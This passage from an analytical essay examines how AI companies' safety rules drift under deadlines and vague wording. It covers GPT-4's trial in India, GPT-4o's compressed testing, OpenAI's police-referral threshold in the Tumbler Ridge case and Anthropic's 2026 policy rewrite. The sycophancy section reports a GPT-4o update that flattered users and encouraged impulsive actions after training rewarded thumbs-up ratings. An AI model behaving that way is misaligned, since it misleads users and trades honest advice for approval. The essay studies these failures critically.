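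One mid-twentieth-century American plant is weak evidence about AI companies, but the mechanism is plausible for them. Staff may treat a rule as mock bureaucracy if their employer adopted it to satisfy a government or the press and nobody inside believes it prevents harm.

Gouldner also found that tolerating breaches causes trouble later. The plant's managers had long been lenient about several rules, and workers came to feel entitled to that leniency. When a new manager began to enforce the rules, the workers' resentment contributed to an unofficial strike. If an AI company suddenly enforces a neglected rule, its staff may likewise see the enforcement as the breach. Norms that nobody has written down clearly, such as those on talking to outsiders, are even easier to dispute.

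### The arithmetic of precedent

Suppose a company gives its testers 14 days with each new model. Its managers informally understand that they may cut the time by up to 15% from the last release if a launch date requires it. If they make the full cut for n releases in a row, the testers have 14 × 0.85ⁿ days.

Shorter tests find fewer flaws. Suppose that some models have a serious flaw, that 14 days of testing would find it 90% of the time, and that testers who have not yet found it have the same chance of finding it each day.

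| Release | Testing time (days) | Cut since the last release (days) | Chance of missing the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any cuts | 14.0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 11.9 | 2.1 | 14% |
| 2 | 10.1 | 1.8 | 19% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 24% |
| 4 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 30% |
| 5 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 36% |

By the fifth release, the testers have lost more than half their time and are over three times as likely to miss a flawed model. Yet no manager has cut much more than two days, and each cut is smaller than the one before, so the last manager could truthfully claim to have been the most cautious. If the company had instead measured the 15% from the original 14 days, testing time could never have fallen below 11.9 days.

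The managers would be slow to learn of the mistake from experience. If one model in twenty has the flaw, there is a 94% chance that the company gets through all five releases without letting out a flawed model. The managers would then have five successful releases as evidence that six days is enough, much as NASA had its safe returns.

Testing time would shrink even if the cuts happened only at some releases. If only half of all releases faced a tight deadline, and nobody restored the lost days when there was more time, the testers would have about 6.4 days on average after ten releases.

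The number of days is a crude measure of testing. If better software lets the team run in six days all the tests that used to take fourteen, requiring fourteen would waste time without making the testing more thorough. But a manager who wants an earlier launch can always offer this explanation, so somebody needs to check whether it is true.

### When drift is likely

In this example, drift happens only if every cut goes through and becomes the starting point for the next. Several conditions make this more likely.

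Deadlines push testing time down. Without them, some releases would get more time than the last and others less, and the changes would roughly cancel out. Vague wording makes each cut hard to oppose. The first cut breaks a rule that requires "at least 14 days", but an instruction to do "adequate testing" sets no specific limit, so a tester who objects to losing 1.3 days has to argue about what "adequate" means.

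If nobody records how long each test took and why, the last release becomes the only baseline people remember, and new staff will not know there was ever another. A written reason also helps the next manager see that an exception depended on special circumstances, such as a model that differed only slightly from one already tested.

When the manager granting exceptions has a promotion that depends on the launch, the manager benefits from a saved day while users bear most of the added risk. In the delegation model this is a bias, and the best response was a fixed cap. If each exception resets the cap for the next, the bias accumulates.

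Staff are also more likely to drift from the rules when nobody outside the team checks its decisions, because the only people who could object are those who want to finish the work. A breach that someone notices and tolerates may do more damage than one that nobody notices, because staff learn from it which rules they can ignore.

NASA is a partial counterexample, because it held formal reviews and recorded its waivers but still drifted from its original standard. Records help only if somebody uses them to compare current practice with that standard. None of these conditions seems strictly necessary, and the studies by Vaughan, Snook and Gouldner do not measure how much each one adds. The case for them rests on the arithmetic and a few detailed histories. Three episodes at OpenAI and its partner Microsoft provide a limited test.

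### GPT-4 in India, 2022

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine with users in India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) describes a complaint posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022 that the chatbot, "Sidney", was misbehaving. After Microsoft publicly presented the new Bing in February 2023, many more users reported similar behaviour.

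Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, alleged in a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald that Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India without the board's approval. He said some OpenAI employees believed that the chatbot contained a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced unreleased model. He also said the board learned of the test from reports of strange behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider launch. His account was second-hand, because he was repeating what he had been told about the lack of approval.

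Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, initially disputed all this. He said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had approved it.

Later accounts support Kokotajlo on the main point. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders and wrote that Altman did not tell OpenAI's board of directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it.

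These accounts may not be independent, since several people at OpenAI could have been repeating the same internal story. The trial did not settle the matter either, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's turn towards profit. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed the claims.

The test may have broken a written rule. In a paper for the British government's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) dates the joint board's processes to 2021 and explains that a model needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment" if it crossed a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on. If the same wording applied in November 2022, a public trial of GPT-4 would very probably have required a review, and running it without one would have broken the rule unless somebody had granted an exception.

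But Microsoft published that description almost a year after the test, and the wording in force at the time is not public. Someone could have argued that a limited trial was not a release. Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" also leaves some doubt about which body had authority in 2022, though a process can exist before the committee that runs it gets its final name. A breach seems more likely than not, but the public evidence does not prove one.

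If the critics are right, the case fits several of the conditions for drift. The board had no reliable way to find out about a trial that Microsoft did not report, and it tolerated the breach once it knew. Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because she thought that, before the technology became more powerful, the company needed processes that people reliably followed. A single incident is not drift, however, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether the board was also bypassed in later trials.

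*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, also testified at the trial that Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. Whatever Altman knew or intended, an unwritten exception made the dispute possible. If OpenAI had required a signed waiver, Murati could have asked to see it.

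### The testing of GPT-4o, 2024

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first major opportunity to apply its new safety framework. When OpenAI announced the framework in late 2023, Anna Tong reported that it left decisions to executives, which the board could reverse.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, said that testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. One of three anonymous sources said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." Fortune (2024), also citing people familiar with the matter, put the testing time at nine days, though the two reports may have counted different things.

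OpenAI denied that it had cut corners. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but pointed to extensive internal and external tests and to multimedia features that the company had held back for further safety work. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it".

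He also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. The team knew in April that time would be short and agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. Staff held dry runs for a few weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI states that red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to successive versions for several months before deployment. This is consistent with the Post's report, because months of work on earlier versions can precede a rushed week of formal tests on the final one.

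None of these accounts identifies a written minimum testing period or any other clause that OpenAI broke. The employee who spoke of failing at the process may have meant that the company neglected its framework's purpose, which is a serious criticism but does not by itself establish a breach. On the public evidence, the compressed schedule was a use of discretion that OpenAI's own staff judged poor.

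Two of the conditions for drift were clearly present. Leaders had set a deadline, and some of the people who agreed to the short schedule had an interest in meeting it. The Safety Advisory Group served as a check, but the preparedness team warned the group that it would have little time to analyse the results. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this moved real authority towards the people who had run the tests.

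GPT-4o was the framework's first major use, so there was no established practice under it from which the short schedule could have drifted. The schedule mattered because it could become a baseline for later releases. OpenAI's staff seem to have seen this danger. The preparedness representative recalled that they told one another, "Let's not do it again", and Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

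### The sycophancy update, 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

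OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of the decision. The company had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

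The new model did well on the automated tests, and most of the signals from a small trial with real users were good. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, thought it felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

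OpenAI does not appear to have broken a written launch rule. The model did fall short of a stated aim, because OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. But the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. The people who approved the update therefore had the discretion to do so, and they used it badly.

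The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. In the hiring study, managers who often overrode a test did worse, but that test predicted what the firms cared about. OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy at all, and the user trial could reward it, so good scores were no reason to dismiss the experts' unease. If the experts had complained about something the tests measured well, launching might have been reasonable.

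This case gives only limited support to the theories of drift. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, but its account contains no evidence that reviews had weakened over time. The gap in the reviews seems to have been there from the start. Vague authority did contribute, because nobody had settled how much an expert's bad feeling should count against good numbers. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, though it later concluded that no launch is really "small".

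The company then replaced this discretion with a written rule. It promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. This openly made the baseline stricter, whereas the alleged response in the Indian test was to let the matter pass.

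### Why organisations need some bending of the rules

Forbidding staff to adapt any rule would probably not prevent drift, and Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) explains why. Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have too many cases, too little time and conflicting instructions, so they have to choose which rules to apply fully and which to apply quickly. Their habits become the policy that the public experiences. Lipsky thought this was unavoidable in such jobs, though it did not always turn out well, since overworked staff may favour the easiest cases.

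Trade unions have used the same dependence to put pressure on employers. In a work-to-rule, staff do exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing more, and the service slows down even though nobody disobeys. British railway workers caused so much disruption this way in 1972 that the government obtained a court order for a cooling-off period. They also refused overtime, as staff in such disputes often do, so the delays overstate the effect of obedience alone. Still, if staff can disrupt the trains by following the rulebook to the letter, normal service evidently depends on their not doing so.

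AI companies need this kind of flexibility too. Late on the Sunday after the sycophantic update went out, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm while it prepared to restore the old model. The restoration took about 24 hours. If every prompt edit had needed a full launch review, users would have spent longer with a chatbot that encouraged harmful impulses. OpenAI does not say who approved the edit or whether its rules allowed for such an emergency.

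Disclosure separates useful adaptation from unaccountable departure better than good intentions do, because nearly everyone who bends a rule believes they have a good reason. The test is whether the person tells someone who is entitled to object and does not share in the gain, early enough for the objection to matter. In an emergency, that may mean acting first and reporting within hours. By this test, the GPT-4o schedule was partly accountable, since the Safety Advisory Group knew about it beforehand, though the leaders who agreed to it had also chosen the launch date. The Indian trial fails the test if the safety board did learn of it from users' complaints.

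Engineers and managers at NASA discussed the O-rings openly for years, so disclosure alone would not have been enough there. An adaptation also needs to end, either when staff return to the written rule or when the company changes the rule by its proper procedure, as it would amend a safety framework. Until then, someone should add up the exceptions and compare the total with the original standard. In the testing example, the fifth manager would have to ask to cut 7.8 days from 14, which is much harder to approve than a cut of 1.1 days from 7.3.

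## Writing rules that limit judgment

A 14-day minimum for testing is harder to weaken than a standard of "adequate testing". But someone has to choose the number, defend it and accept that it will sometimes be wrong, so a company needs to know which decisions are worth that trouble.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice lawmakers face between the two. A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because the drafter has to decide in advance what people should do. But a standard takes more work to use, because the people acting under it, and anyone who later judges their conduct, have to work out what it requires each time. The drafter does the extra work for a rule only once, so rules suit decisions that staff make often and that resemble one another.

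Suppose a company needs 400 hours of staff time to research and draft a rule on when to report violent users to the police, but only 40 hours to agree on a standard such as "report serious threats". Each case then takes one hour under the rule and three under the standard, because reviewers have to debate what "serious" means. The rule takes 360 more hours to prepare but saves two hours per case, so the company recovers the extra time after 180 cases. That takes about a month at a company with 2,000 cases a year, but nine years at one with 20, and by then the product will probably have changed too much for the rule to be useful.

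A rule also gives people better guidance before they act than a standard does. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas what a standard requires is decided only after they act. A reviewer told to "report serious threats" may not learn what counts as "serious" until a board inquiry reviews the decision.

Rules don't have to be crude, though people often object that they are. Kaplow treats a rule's level of detail as separate from whether it settles a matter in advance. "Report every user who mentions a gun" is crude because it is so short. The drafter can add conditions and still settle the matter in advance, though a longer rule takes more work to write and learn.

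Courts usually apply the law to other people's conduct, but managers at a company may write a vague standard, act under it, and judge the results. That would give them an interest in keeping the standard vague. Comparing only the costs of drafting and applying a standard leaves out this interest.

### Why rules give some wrong answers

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it serves its purpose badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults drive. A restaurant's "no dogs" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a pig or a bear. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can fail in circumstances its drafter could not have imagined.

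A reviewer could treat the rule as a rule of thumb and drop it whenever it gives a bad result, or she could follow it even then. Schauer also describes a compromise, in which she decides each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule as one of them. This returns the decision to the person whose judgment the rule was supposed to limit. If she is overworked or worried about bad publicity, that will also affect her view of whether to follow the rule. Schauer thinks people often overstate the argument that rules provide certainty, and he concentrates on how rules allocate power. A company that chooses a rule accepts some wrong answers so that the reviewer does not decide which cases are exceptional.

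A company should still count the wrong answers a rule produces. Suppose each one is as bad as losing 100 hours of work. If the rule produces one more error per hundred cases than the standard would, that adds the equivalent of an hour to the average case, and the rule needs 360 cases to break even instead of 180. With two more errors per hundred, it never breaks even. The rule may instead produce fewer errors, because tired reviewers apply standards inconsistently. A company could compare the error rates by giving the same sample of old cases to two groups of staff, one using the rule and the other using the standard, although somebody would still have to decide what the right answers were.

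### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the police named her as the suspect in an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attack killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard.

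About a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the authorities, and some of them wanted to. Accounts differ on who decided against it. The Decoder attributes the decision to management, while Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), also relying on the Journal, attributes it to the staff. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* names the company's leaders, but Edelson is a law firm campaigning for OpenAI to disclose more, and it also relied on press reports. In its statement to the broadcaster behind 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral and attributed the decision to the company as a whole.

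The reports also differ on the threshold OpenAI applied. The Decoder quotes it as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and The Standard as a "credible or imminent plan". The difference matters because the attack came about eight months after the conversations, and a credible plan for an attack that far away would meet the "or" threshold but not the "and" one. Most accounts have "and", so the "or" may be a mistake.

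If the threshold required imminence and staff found no sign of it, they followed the rule, and any fault lies mainly with whoever wrote it. If the threshold required only credibility, staff may have misapplied it. The two cases call for different remedies, so it would help to know the exact wording in force in June 2025.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Despite the ban, the shooter had stayed on the service through a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had published her name, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

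After a meeting in Ottawa that Canadian ministers called "disappointing", OpenAI announced changes to its safety protocols. In *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*, company representative O'Leary said OpenAI would report the same account to the police if it found it now. This commits the company to a different result on the same facts, but that result could come from a new threshold or a broader reading of the old one. The promise is also easier to make now that the user's later actions are known. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April 2026. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, who had already argued for a national threshold, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

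OpenAI told the Globe and Mail, according to Edelson, that referring users to the police too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. Critics should take this concern seriously, but how much weight it deserves depends on how many harmless users OpenAI would refer under each threshold.

Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 accounts a year that describe violence, and ten of these users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict threshold, reviewers report five of the ten and 2% of everyone else, or about 200 harmless people. Under a looser one, they report eight of the ten and 20% of everyone else, or about 2,000. The looser threshold therefore leads them to report three more attackers and about 1,800 more harmless people. Even under the strict threshold, they report about 40 harmless users for every attacker they report.

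The numbers are invented, but some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable while attackers are rare and conversations are ambiguous. The harm from reporting also depends on what officers do with a report, since a quiet check of their own records does far less harm than an armed visit. The company's leaders or a legislature should decide beforehand, in writing, how many such visits are worth one prevented attack, because a reviewer looking at a single alarming conversation cannot settle that question.

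### What a usable rule contains

A rule needs a trigger, meaning the facts that oblige someone to act. "Concerning behaviour" is a poor trigger because staff must judge the case before they know whether the rule applies. "Describes seriously injuring other people" is better because two reviewers reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether it applies. The trigger can be broad if it only sends the account to a specialist.

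The specialist should be a named decision-maker, identified by job title if not by name. A dozen people can have a useful discussion, but if none of them has the authority to decide, they may fail to make a report simply because they cannot agree. Naming one position also lets everyone know whom to ask afterwards.

The rule should list the permitted grounds for the decision, and listing the forbidden ones may be just as useful. For example, a referral officer may consider whether the user has a weapon, but not whether the story would embarrass the company.

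The company will often lack evidence about a user, such as whether they are an adult, own a gun or are writing a novel. If the rule sets no default for these cases, staff who are unsure will usually do nothing, because that requires no paperwork. The drafter therefore has to decide whether the company would rather risk acting wrongly or failing to act when it should. OpenAI set a default in another area when it treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not show that they hadn't. Applying the same default to users would be harder to defend, since the company could send the police to people only because they hadn't proved their innocence.

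Someone must be able to grant exceptions, or staff will make their own. Schauer notes that narrowing a no-dogs rule to let in a guide dog seems a smaller assertion of authority than extending it to bears, though he warns that this depends on which errors one thinks worse. Extending a rule on police reports means reporting a user whose conduct does not meet it, which exposes the user to the police. Narrowing the rule means withholding a report that it requires, which may expose strangers to violence. Both should need permission from someone senior to the company officer applying the rule.

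Written reasons let a reviewer check whether the officer used a permitted ground, and they record any disagreement. If a rule has an expiry date, the company has to review it. Without one, a threshold chosen when the service was small may stay in place unreviewed long after the service has hundreds of millions of users. Reviewers need to see the accounts that the officer chose not to report, because the missed attackers are among them.

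The following draft is illustrative and is not any company's policy. A real version would need advice from lawyers, police and specialists in assessing threats.

1. A reviewer who reads a conversation in which a user describes killing or seriously injuring other people must send the account to the duty referral officer within one hour, unless the conversation is plainly fiction, news or research.
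2. The duty referral officer decides within 12 hours whether to inform the police where the user lives. If the officer is absent, the deputy named on the rota decides.
3. The officer must inform the police if there are reasonable grounds to believe (a) that the user intends to hurt other people and (b) that the user has chosen a target, place or time, or has or is seeking a weapon. The harm need not be imminent. If it could happen within 24 hours, the officer must telephone the emergency services at once. The officer may not consider publicity or cost to the company.
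4. If the officer cannot settle point (a) by the deadline, an outside threat-assessment specialist decides it within a further 24 hours. If point (a) is met and the officer cannot settle point (b), the officer must treat it as met.
5. Only the head of user safety may withhold a report that clause 3 requires, and only because the report would itself put someone in danger. Only the head of user safety may authorise a report that clause 3 does not require.
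6. The officer must record the evidence on both sides, the ground for the decision and any colleague's disagreement. The head of user safety must send each exception, with reasons, to the board's safety committee within seven days.
7. This rule expires after twelve months unless the committee renews it. Before renewal, someone outside the safety team must examine a sample of cases, including accounts that the officer did not report.

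The draft leaves room for judgment in the words "reasonable grounds" and "plainly fiction". It uses rules for what recurs in every case, such as deadlines and who decides, and a standard for the user's intentions, which vary too much to define in advance. This follows Kaplow's reasoning that rules suit situations that are frequent and similar.

It might not have led to a report in June 2025. Press accounts mention scenarios of gun violence, but it is unclear whether these expressed an intention. The case would at least have gone to one officer, and to an outside specialist if she was unsure, and the employees who wanted to call the police would have had their view on record. The attack was still eight months away, but that would not have counted against a report.

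Clause 4 will also lead to some harmless people being reported to the police, because it counts missing evidence against the user. A company that found this too harsh could reverse the default and keep watching the account instead, though the user could evade that by opening a second account. The exception in clause 5 exists partly because some police forces endanger the people reported to them.

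### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The large developers' safety frameworks specify who decides on model releases, but their exceptions are looser than those in the draft. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company has since revised.

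| Company | Who decides | Who can overrule | What permits an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Safeguards may deviate from the published description if the company tracks and reports noteworthy deviations |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Board | A rival's release without comparable safeguards, after confirmation and public acknowledgement |
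| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate" corporate bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | Nobody named | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols |

Anthropic gives the most detail about its officer, who approves decisions, oversees the policy's implementation, makes judgment calls about its meaning and proposes changes to it. This makes it clear whom to ask, but it also means that the same person interprets the policy and helps make decisions under it. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The board and the trust receive every risk report, but ordinarily only after both executives have approved it.

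The policy's exception for deviations lets staff depart from a safeguard that Anthropic has described without anyone's advance consent, provided the company reports noteworthy changes, generally in its next risk report. Since these reports appear every three to six months, a temporary deviation could begin and end before any outsider hears of it. Anthropic also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

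OpenAI comes closer to a proper expiry clause in its Frontier Governance Framework. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. A reviewer can later check whether any of those conditions has arisen. The company is less exact about how much risk it will accept. It defines severe harm partly by number, as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but gives no figure for how likely such an incident may be. A one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-a-hundred chance of such an incident both involve "severe harm", so the threshold alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model.

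In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. On governance, which covers who decides and who checks, the median was 20%. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have reached 75%, so most companies lacked provisions that at least one competitor had already adopted.

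Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. Three others mentioned a similar role, and the median score on this criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

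These percentages measure how much a company has promised in writing, so a careless company with a thorough document would score better than a careful one with a short document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that scoring involves subjective judgment. They work or worked at SaferAI, and the criteria build on an earlier proposal led by one of them, so a reader who doubts that nuclear power is the right model for AI will give the scores less weight. Their finding about vague wording is stronger because anyone can check the quotations.

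The study dates from December 2025. Two months later, Anthropic replaced the policy that had earned the top score, so the 34% does not describe its current rules. The new rules add risk reports and outside review but drop some of the earlier commitments.

### Rewriting a rule: Anthropic in 2026

A company that can amend its own rules still has discretion over everything in them. If it dislikes the result a rule produces, it can change the rule. Such an amendment may be lawful and even wise, but the power to amend still needs limits much like those on other decisions.

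Anthropic's earlier policy tied required safeguards to a model's abilities. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it promised to reduce the interim risk promptly to an acceptable level, regardless of what its competitors did. Many readers took this as a commitment to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company now says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. Its own goals moved into a published roadmap, and it describes them as public goals that it will grade itself against rather than hard commitments.

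Anthropic still has a conditional duty to delay. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and the duty ends once it no longer believes that it does.

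Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his personal reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay published the same day. The old policy's next levels implied protecting a model's weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without a pause, potentially for years, or something close to one. He argued that a pause by one company would mostly let less careful rivals move ahead.

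Karnofsky also thought the policy was damaging the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause and seriously harmed the business, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But when a rule attaches a drastic consequence to a finding, staff who have lost discretion over the consequence have an incentive to avoid it by using their discretion over the finding.

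The evidence about a model can also stay ambiguous for a long time. Anthropic adopted its stricter "ASL-3" protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after considerable work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects long periods of this ambiguity, during which a company that stopped might seem to be raising a false alarm.

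His account is also some of the best available evidence that written commitments change behaviour. He believes the old policy got Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with certain weapons. The work involved many teams with different priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. He recalls that when colleagues considered changing a safeguard, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next safety report. He is describing his own project and has no other company to compare it with, so the effect may be smaller than it looked to him.

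The security commitment worked less well, partly because it was vague. Some employees thought it required them to stop even sophisticated colleagues with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky considers the broader goal unrealistic in the time available and thinks Anthropic probably met the narrower one even without its most prominent security project. With a clearer standard, the company would have known much earlier that it was either attempting too much or had nearly finished.

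Critics objected more to how Anthropic had presented the old policy than to the new text. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the policy, unlike the company's vaguer assurances, was an explicit commitment he should hold it to. He exempted Karnofsky from this criticism because Karnofsky's statements had seemed consistent. Another commenter disputed that, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

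Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, although it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He argues that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that not every policy change should be hard. That is reasonable, but the people who judged whether the reasons were good worked for the company that the promise had constrained, and outsiders who relied on the promise had no say. GovAI saw some value in Anthropic's candour about what it could not do alone, but feared that other developers would weaken their commitments too.

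There is also more than one way to address the pressure Karnofsky complained about. Anthropic reduced the consequences of the finding, which should make its risk reports more honest. It could instead have kept the consequences and given the finding to someone with nothing to lose by it, such as an outside evaluator. That would not have helped if the required safeguards were unachievable, but it would have dealt with the distorted judgment without giving up the constraint. The new policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewer comments on the company's reasoning, but the company still makes the decision.

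The timing of the change counts in Anthropic's favour. Karnofsky wanted to rewrite the policy before a threshold forced a change, because a last-minute revision would have looked like an escape. The company also published its reasons, so the change differed from the unnoticed drift that Vaughan and Snook described. Yet open amendments can add up just as exceptions do. Anthropic had issued four further versions by July 2026, though some tightened the rules, for example by giving the trust power over the choice of outside reviewers.

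Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect. The two people who apply the policy can therefore propose loosening it, and the public may not learn of the change until that day. A notice period would make this process harder to abuse. If a looser rule took effect only 60 days after publication, and never applied to a model already under assessment, executives could still correct a bad policy but could not rewrite it to get a particular model released. In an emergency, amendments that make the rules stricter could be exempt from the notice period.

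### When a named office disappears

A company can also change its rules without amending them, by abolishing the office that is supposed to carry them out. The Financial Times reportedly wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which had run the evaluations of GPT-4o. That report is unverified and is no basis for judging OpenAI. But companies often reorganise, and few rules provide for it.

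Some duties would survive such a change. If OpenAI abolished the post of head of preparedness, others could still propose updates to its Frontier Governance Framework. A duty that belongs to only one office is more fragile. If only a particular team may certify that tests are complete, abolishing that team could block every release, or managers could decide that the requirement had lapsed. The second reading is more convenient for managers, and the people most likely to object would have just lost their jobs or moved elsewhere.

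Moving the duty to another team avoids the gap but may weaken the rule. If the group that builds the product takes over the evaluations, the wording stays the same and someone still signs the form, but that person has more to gain from an early launch. In the delegation model, the signer's bias has grown but the limits on discretion have not changed, so limits that once worked well may now be too loose.

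To deal with this, a drafter should name a successor for each office and specify that any approval required from the office counts as refused until the successor has taken over. The company should also treat the transfer of a safety duty as an amendment, with the same approval and publication as a change to the text, so that somebody outside the reorganisation has to ask whether the new office is as independent as the old one.

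## Approval and access controls on changes to live systems and tests

Even a clear rule against engineers editing the live prompt on their own does not limit their discretion until something enforces it. Change control requires someone to review, approve and log a change before it takes effect, and access controls limit who can make the change.

### From request to rollback

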